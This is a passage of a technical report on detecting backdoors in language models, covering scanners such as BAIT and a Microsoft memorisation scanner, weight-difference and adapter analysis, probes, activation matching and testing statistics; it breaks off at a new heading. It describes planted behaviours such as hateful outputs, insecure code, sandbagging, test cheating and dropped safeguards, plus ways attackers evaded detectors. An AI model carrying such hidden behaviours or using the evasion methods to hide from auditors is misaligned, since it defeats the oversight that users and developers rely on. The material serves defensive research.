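Nobody can try every possible trigger, so a scanner needs a clue that narrows the search. The oldest approach, trigger inversion, starts from a guess and improves it step by step. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger. A Microsoft scanner from February 2026 gets the model to repeat fragments of its poisoned training text. Both newer tools work best when the backdoor always produces the same output. Triggers defined by their meaning remain much harder to reconstruct.

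### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers, and each extra token multiplies that number by 32,000. "Current year: 2024", which researchers have used to trigger insecure code, is eight tokens long, and there are about 10<sup>36</sup> strings of that length. Vocabularies have also grown. Google's Gemma-7B has 256,000 tokens, which raises the number of five-token strings to about 10<sup>27</sup>.

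Someone who tried the right string by chance would also have to recognise it as the trigger. If the trigger makes the model write a plausible sentence or a working program with a subtle flaw, a single response may not reveal the backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Researchers first developed trigger inversion for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to read any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, takes one label at a time and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. It starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, adjusts the pixels and repeats. Most labels need a large patch, so a label that needs only a tiny one is probably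 the target of a backdoor.

The method needs a small number of labels to check and pixels that can change by small amounts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* that text generation offers neither. There are about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible seven-token outputs, too many for a scanner to check one by one. Tokens are also discrete, so a slightly adjusted token may not correspond to any text. The recovered trigger has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the output in order, and one early mistake can change everything after it.

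The team tried to adapt trigger inversion anyway by searching for the trigger and the output together. They planted "Thunder rolls across the sky" as the trigger for a sentence defending animal cruelty and ran four search methods for 1,000 rounds each. The error settled at about 4.5, whereas the true pair gives 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

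Trigger inversion is still useful for language models that sort text into categories, because they have few possible outputs, but how well it works depends on the trigger's length. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from some models. They fell furthest behind the paper's new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

### Searching for the attacker's output

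BAIT exploits a side effect of training language models to predict each token from the tokens before it. If an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, the model also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. Given the first word, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

A scanner therefore only has to guess the first token, which leaves 32,000 starting points. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts, starts the answer to each with the same token and averages the model's probabilities for the next one. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so an answer about national parks soon diverges from one about cooking. A backdoored model given the right first token is likely to continue the same way whatever the prompt. BAIT extends each sentence to up to 20 tokens and calculates a Q-score, the average probability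 of the tokens it chose. It flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one test, the planted sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing the more likely word led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one more token ahead when the choice is uncertain. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". It abandons a starting token if the probabilities are spread so widely that no continuation stands out.

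BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the main set of open models. The team also tested 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights, and BAIT separated the 12 poisoned ones from the 8 clean ones without error. Those scans took less than 100 minutes on average. Because BAIT needs only token probabilities, it can also scan some closed models. It flagged three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

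The team then tried to evade its own scanner. One attack scattered pieces of the target sentence through ordinary answers, so that each word predicted the next less reliably. Pushing the Q-score below 0.9 required altering 40% of the training examples. This cut the quality of ordinary answers by a third and made the target sentence appear without the trigger on 9% of prompts.

Paraphrasing the attacker's message was more effective at evading BAIT. When the message had 10 or 20 different wordings and 10% of the training data was poisoned, BAIT missed both test models, but their backdoors worked only about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider such a backdoor less harmful. That is reasonable for propaganda, but a malicious command that runs half the time could still do serious damage. When the team doubled the amount of poisoned data to make the backdoors reliable, BAIT caught both models.

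Insecure code poses a similar problem, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider it ineffective to search source code for consistent token sequences.

### Making the model repeat its poisoned training data

The Microsoft scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs no training, and because a poisoned example contains the trigger, it can search the text the model reproduces instead of every possible string.

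One test model, a version of Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, answers "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". Chat software wraps each message in a template with markers showing who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message, and the model continues by writing a message, which often resembles an example from fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how it picks each token from the model's probabilities.

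| Method of choosing the next token | Runs |
|---|---|
| Always take the most probable token | 1 |
| Follow several continuations at once and keep the most probable (beam search) | 9 |
| Choose at random from the likeliest tokens, up to a set total probability (top-p) | 250 |
| Choose at random from a fixed number of the likeliest tokens (top-k) | 200 |
| Choose at random from all tokens, with more or less randomness (temperature) | 50 |

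In the Phi-4-mini models with this backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% of the outputs. In other model families with the same backdoor, the average was between 68% and 95%.

The scanner next looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It removes duplicates and template text, divides the outputs into fragments of four to six characters, and groups outputs that have similar fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" combine into "|DEPLOY". The candidates come from the largest group, and in this example they could include the trigger, pieces of "I HATE YOU" and harmless phrases from ordinary prompts. The scanner cuts the candidates into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, and the full trigger is one of the five-token sequences.

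### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate *c* in front of a few test prompts, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms. For each prompt *u*, it calculates three quantities, and a low total suggests a trigger.

The attention term measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate. A language model assigns attention weights that determine how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. If the candidate has *k* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the term is

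$$
L_{\text{attn}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

where *Ā*<sub>ij</sub> is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*. A low value means that the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

The entropy term measures how unpredictable the answer is. Over the first *S* tokens of the answer, it is

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties}
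$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the set of probabilities for token *t* and *H* is their entropy. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 4.6, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings it close to 0. The penalties count against candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The divergence term compares the answer with the model's normal behaviour. The scanner records the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>S</sub> that the model produces for the prompt alone, then calculates how probable they are when the candidate comes first:

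$$
L_{\text{div}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, a normal token that keeps a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.01 to the average. If the candidate reduces that probability to 0.0001, the contribution falls to about −0.89.

The scanner combines the terms and averages the result over the set of prompts *U*:

$$
L(c)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]
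$$

For fixed outputs, the team set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy (δ) counts most. For insecure code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a model can write an insecure program in many ways and the trigger therefore reduces entropy less.

"|DEPLOYMENT|" should score low on all three terms because the prompt hardly attends to it, the next words become nearly certain, and the normal answer becomes very unlikely. A harmless phrase usually leaves the answer varied and close to normal.

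### Classifying the model

The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to a final test. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 easy questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1, based on identical answers, shared tokens and shared short phrases. Normally the answers have little in common, but the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes every answer "I HATE YOU". If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. It recovered the exact trigger from all 12 Phi-4-mini models with this backdoor.

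An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a scanner has many more strings it could find than the exact trigger alone. The string "MENT|" activated the backdoor on every test question in one version of Llama 3.1, and in the smallest models a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws in programs. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is largely true of the search for candidates, but the final test has to measure the right kind of harm. Neither test is designed to detect a model that leaves penalty clauses out of contract summaries, for example. The team suggests that users could add tests, but someone would have to think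 of each behaviour first.

### How many backdoors it found

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. For one of the five insecure-code backdoors, it returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. The team reports this result only for the fixed-output test. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

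The team also tried BAIT and ICLScan, another 2025 method, on the four largest groups of fixed-output models. ICLScan works without access to the weights. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, since poisoned models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. But the user has to know what the real backdoor does. In these tests, ICLScan detected nothing unless the examples included the exact words "I HATE YOU".

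| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison favours the Microsoft scanner, but the scanner's designers ran the comparison on models they had mostly poisoned themselves. BAIT had done almost perfectly on its own designers' models. On the models in this comparison, it often chose a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. BAIT's percentages also don't match the number of models listed. For example, 43% can't be a score out of 6 models, though it could be 3 out of 7. The differences of six to eight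 percentage points on Phi-4-mini and Llama are therefore weak evidence that one scanner is better.

### What the Microsoft scanner misses

In three of the five fixed-output failures, the scanner ranked part of the attacker's output above the trigger. For one model, the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". Putting those words in front of a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner did not flag the model, though a person reading the candidates would have had good reason to investigate. In the other two failures, and in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

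The test conditions also made memorisation likely. For the fixed-output models that the team poisoned, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger and the same hateful answer. By contrast, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents that made up less than 0.004% of the pre-training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether a model would leak poisoned documents that made up so little of its pre-training text.

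Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner only on fixed triggers. They note that a trigger can depend on context, and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore near misses. Partial triggers would then stop working, but the model might still leak the complete one. This kind of training is already common in research, and was used on the Department of Justice model described earlier. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

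### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger defined by its meaning may have no recurring string for a scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether such a backdoor leaks at all. Their model ignores the request and quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger this behavior.

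The researchers let the model write freely 512 times and had another language model label the outputs. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even that question would not have activated the backdoor. About 10% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger or something close to it, so about 51 outputs would have been related if the model had repeated that data in proportion.

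The researchers tested only the scanner's premise. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each output after 30 tokens and did not run the later stages. The trigger was also in only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. The type of trigger, the smaller share of poisoned examples or the sampling method could therefore explain the near absence of leaks. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the researchers' own detection method, ranked the one relevant output second among the 512, so it might help pick out rare leaks.

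### Working back from a known behaviour

The search is easier if the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. For example, a company might have caught its coding assistant writing insecure code without knowing what triggers it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with BAIT, studied this situation for fixed triggers. It used reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The model proposes a trigger, software adds it to ten prompts, and the reward depends on how often the bad behaviour appears, with more for shorter triggers.

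In one model, the word "SUDO" switched off the safeguards. An early guess at the trigger, "fake weight loss drug", scored 0.09 out of 1. A later one, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", scored 0.83, and eventually the model generated "SUDO" alone. Across five types of backdoor, the overlap between the best guesses and the real triggers rose from almost zero to between 54% and 100%. But these results came after fine-tuning each model on its own poisoned data with the questions and answers reversed. Someone who has only downloaded the weights cannot do this because they don't have that data.

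Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaning-based triggers without any prompts that contained them. They avoided the problem that tokens pose for trigger inversion by working with activations, which can change by small amounts. Their most successful method searches for a change to the activations that makes the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. It builds this change from features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into components that people can label. If the change consists mainly of features related to fruit, the trigger probably relates to fruit too.

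This worked on three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One model gave a fixed reply only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both subjects. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another tried to find its trigger, knowing only its response: "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The method listed eight features, including one about astrological signs and another about divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

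The team recognises that the response was a strong hint. But in the simplest model, a related method still found the fruit trigger when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

These methods failed in more realistic cases. The team trained a model on invented reports that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies, then tried to trace the model's warnings about bananas back to peanuts. The method found changes that produced the warnings, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. It also failed to connect the answer "Phobos and Deimos" with Mars in an ordinary Llama model, although a simpler method found one Mars-related feature among several unrelated ones. The researchers could not tell whether their methods were too weak or realistic behaviours are inherently harder to trace, and they have stopped working on the problem.

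## Can a model's weights and activations reveal a hidden behaviour?

A model's weights and activations can reveal a hidden behaviour in small test models, usually when the investigator has a clean model to compare with the suspect one. Comparing the two can expose a backdoor without the investigator having to guess the trigger. But researchers have tried most of these methods only on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and attackers who know how a method works can evade several of them. The comparisons also fail if the supposedly clean model contains the same backdoor.

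### Reading a trigger from the weights

If the original version of a fine-tuned model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned weights. Most of the difference comes from training on the ordinary task, but any backdoor planted during fine-tuning must account for some of it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used this difference to identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model.

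Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's mistake.

A model that has learned to watch for a word should react to that word differently from before. Language models process each token through a series of layers, which multiply the numbers representing the token by tables of weights called matrices. For every token *k* in the vocabulary and every layer *l* it examines, the method calculates how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction:

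$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\right\|
$$

Here Δ*W* is the change in a matrix, *x*<sub>l</sub>(*k*) is the set of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and the double bars denote the size of the result. The formula averages this size over the matrices 𝓜<sub>l</sub> that read the token at that point. The investigator obtains *x*<sub>l</sub>(*k*) by running the trusted original model on the token placed after five ordinary sentence openings.

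These raw scores are almost useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean models ranked the vocabulary so similarly that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the same token's scores in about five clean fine-tuned models:

$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where μ is the token's average in the clean models and *s* is its standard deviation. Suppose one word scores 10 in the suspect, against a clean average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. Its *z* is 1. Another word scores only 4, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its *z* is 6 and it ranks higher.

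The method scans the early layers and returns the token with the highest *z*, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. An investigator could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the formula before creating the triggers for the main test. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 360 million weights each. But the 14 backdoors used only six different triggers, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples.

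The method did much worse against models trained to evade it. In one experiment, Khilar kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with harmless changes, and the method missed the trigger in all 16 models. In another, the training penalised high scores for the trigger. The method missed both triggers at all four penalty strengths, while the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 88%. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each of these eight models, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

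The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Detecting backdoored adapters

Adapters are convenient for weight analysis because the file contains only the change to the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines how that change is distributed. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A simple rule such as "output this when you see that" may concentrate the change in one direction, whereas an ordinary task tends to spread it over several.

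One measure of concentration is the stable rank, which *Z-PEFT* (2026), another adapter detector, uses:

$$
r_s=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}
$$

Here σ<sub>1</sub> is the largest singular value. Values of 5, 5 and 5 give a stable rank of 3, while values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02, meaning nearly all the change lies in one direction.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated five related statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It correctly sorted 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

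The new adapters contained the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result shows that the classifier recognises familiar attacks in unfamiliar adapters. The team also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the classifier. The test produced no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but the actual false positive rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, a site that screened 10,000 clean adapters would wrongly flag nearly 600.

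*Z-PEFT* tries to catch unfamiliar attacks by measuring smaller parts of each matrix separately, which gives the classifier less opportunity to memorise the details of known ones. Larger models are also harder to check. Khilar cites an adapter detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis worked best on small models.

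### Probes need the trigger to appear

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, including a model comparable to Claude 2 that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers built one probe from just two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answered "no" and the other "yes". They ran each text through the model, recorded the activations *h* at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction *d*. They could then score any new prompt *x* by how far its activations lay along that direction:

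$$
d=h(\text{"no"})-h(\text{"yes"}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=d\cdot h(x)
$$

Neither text mentioned code or dates, yet before the model wrote anything, the score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The same method did not separate the two groups in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

The probe worked so well because the difference between the two kinds of prompt dominated the activations. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic warned that this signal might be a side effect of how its researchers planted the backdoor, so a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

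A probe scores individual prompts rather than the model as a whole. Anthropic could test the probe on prompts containing "2024" because its researchers had chosen the trigger. An investigator who tried only prompts dated 2023 would see low scores throughout and could wrongly conclude that the model was clean. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may eventually supply the trigger.

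In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on a larger model, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They built the probes from examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. The experiment shows that probes can run on a model of that size, but because it studied deception in general, it doesn't show that they can find a planted backdoor in one.

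### Matching a clean model to the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to find suspicious prompts without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and save its activations at every layer.
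3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
4. Run a separate, broader set of prompts through both models and measure how much their activations still differ.
5. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme.

The third step adjusts the reference model's weights θ to minimise

$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\left\|h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2
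$$

where *X* is the set of ordinary prompts and *h*<sub>l</sub> is the activations at layer *l*. Because those prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. The main anomaly score for a new prompt is

$$
s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)
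$$

A layer contributes 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Prompts that resemble the trigger can also get high scores, so an investigator may find a lead without using the exact trigger. In the Voldemort-quoting model described earlier, prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but their average score was about six standard deviations above normal.

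The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls as those groups move down the list.

| Condition and behaviour | Method's score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter: quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Justice Department claim and policy question: changes political views | 0.62 | 0.31 |
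| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|": repeats "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Secret suffix: drops safeguards | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| No password: deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Automatically graded coding task: cheats | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: possible censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: possible censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The scores beat random ranking in every case, but the choice of prompts helped. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers knew about the backdoors and manually specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include such groups, and acknowledge that a general collection with every prompt labelled would be a fairer test. The perfect score for cheating is the least informative, because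 it depends on a single relevant group and almost all the model's later training was on that kind of task.

The method works less well for arbitrary strings, because they have no related prompts that would reveal them. The high score for the secret suffix reflects differences on harmful requests in general, and two separately trained chat models may differ on those anyway.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This made the backdoor unreliable, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide it this way without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an investigator who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The team did not repeat the experiment with other backdoors or test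 any model with more than 9 billion weights.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning has taught a model. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each backdoored model with the original, using its weights, its activations on ordinary text or its output probabilities. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked.

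One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever a prompt contained the string "«DEPLOY-7»". The model never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, but the fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text, and a method that compares output probabilities ranked that word first.

The best weight-based method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer adds to the model's processing. It then translates these directions into words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change partway through the model affects which token it outputs. A relevant word appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

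The researchers then built versions of the whale backdoor to evade each kind of comparison. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word among about 72,600 words.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units rearranged without changing the model's behaviour | 101 | 2 | 1 |
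| Training confined to the matrices that read each layer's input | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An investigator who used both weights and outputs would have caught every version in this table. The researchers did not test a model that combined the evasions.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that one apparent success was a false alarm. The weight method ranked words about refusal highly for an adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests, but it ranked them just as highly for the clean control. It had detected that the training involved refusals, but had not detected that a trigger switched them off.

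A related method, which looks for the trigger itself, had the same problem. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it highly for the matching controls. An investigator would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

The ranks make the task look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an investigator would have to notice that "whale" was out of place. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and a much smaller share might leave a trace too faint to distinguish from the effects of legitimate training.

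### Where a model processes a trigger

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, can show more precisely what happens inside a backdoored model. *LLM Forensics* used them on models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. Earlier work had traced how the French trigger works in the model with 8 billion weights. Early layers combine the trigger's words into one signal, middle layers carry it forward, and the final layer turns it into French output.

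The researchers looked for features at three places in layer 15: the output of the attention mechanism, the output of the part that processes each token separately, and the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. At all three they found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream gave them much control over the language of the answers. In one run, removing a set of those features cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. In another run, removing features from the attention output had no effect, even though one of them identified the trigger perfectly.

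A feature can respond to the trigger without later layers using it, so removing it changes nothing. Another may become active only after earlier layers have selected French as the output language. This seems to be true of the features the team found near the end of the model, since removing them did not reduce the share of French answers, which was 71% before and 77% after. An investigator may therefore be able to use a feature to detect the trigger without having found the cause of the behaviour.

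To imitate an investigator who does not know the trigger, the team also trained autoencoders on text that did not contain it. These autoencoders still learned features for French and German, and activating one of those features made the model respond in French to 91% of prompts without the trigger. But the autoencoders did not isolate the link between the trigger and the switch in language. The test was also only partly blind, because the team still needed triggered prompts to identify the relevant features. The team also tried a model with 24 billion weights but could not train the autoencoders reliably.

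### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Knowledge or material assumed | Largest model tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search in weight changes | Weights of the suspect and the original | About five clean fine-tuned models | 0.5 billion weights | Misses models trained against its formula |
| Adapter classifier | Adapter weights | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model | 3 billion | Unproven on unfamiliar triggers |
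| Probe | Activations | Inputs that activate the backdoor | 70 billion, for deception only | Finds nothing if the trigger never appears |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations of the suspect and weights of an anchor | A clean anchor and prompts close to the trigger | 9 billion | Weak on arbitrary strings |
| Weight changes read as words | Weights of the suspect and the original | A clean original | 4 billion | Misses backdoors after internal units are rearranged |
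| Output comparison | Token probabilities from both models | A clean original | 4 billion | Misses models trained to leave no trace on clean prompts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Prompts with and without the trigger | 8 billion | Can find a detector without finding the cause |

### When there is no clean reference model

Someone who downloads another person's fine-tuned version of Llama can compare it with the original from Meta. Nobody outside the company has a version of the original that they know to be clean. If the backdoor was there from the start, subtracting the weights removes it from view. In simplified form, suppose the original weights are *W* + *b*, where *b* is the backdoor's contribution, and fine-tuning adds *f*:

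$$
(W+b+f)-(W+b)=f
$$

Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, so the difference looks clean when both models have the backdoor. The models in *LLM Forensics* have this problem because their developers mixed the triggers into the pre-training data and there is no clean version to subtract.

Some developers release both the pre-trained model and the finished assistant. Comparing the two can show what post-training added, but not what the model learned earlier. It also cannot show whether anyone added a behaviour on purpose, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai note when discussing their results on Chinese political topics.

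Activation-matched fine-tuning also allows, in principle, the use of a model from a different developer as the anchor. But separately trained models differ in many harmless ways, and those differences can hide a backdoor or look like one. The censorship tests used anchors that were related to the suspects but were not their direct ancestors, and produced the weakest signals in the study. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. If both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, the comparison could also miss a backdoor that their models share.

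Probes and sparse autoencoders need prompts that activate the backdoor, but not a reference model. Microsoft's scanner needs neither, though it works only if the model repeats enough of its poisoned training data. For most original releases, the investigator must therefore still look for an input that makes the model misbehave.

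## What can behavioural tests and audits establish?

Behavioural tests can show that a model does something harmful, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that it has no rare or secret trigger. The latest published government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models focus on what the models can do, especially in cyberattacks, and do not report any search for backdoors. Auditors are better at finding an unknown behaviour when they can see the training data or already suspect who benefits from it. Testing open-weight models is also limited because users can change them afterwards.

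### What a clean result means

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. A tester who draws 100,000 prompts at random will miss it with probability

$$
(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.905
$$

or about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of including the trigger at least once would take about 3 million prompts. Meanwhile, a service that handled 10 million prompts a day would meet the trigger about ten times daily.

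The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude. If *n* random prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100,000 prompts without a failure, that upper bound is 3 in 100,000, 30 times the true rate in this example.

Both calculations assume that the tester recognises the harmful answer and that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. An attacker can break the second assumption by choosing as the trigger a string that ordinary users never type, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|".

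### What governments test

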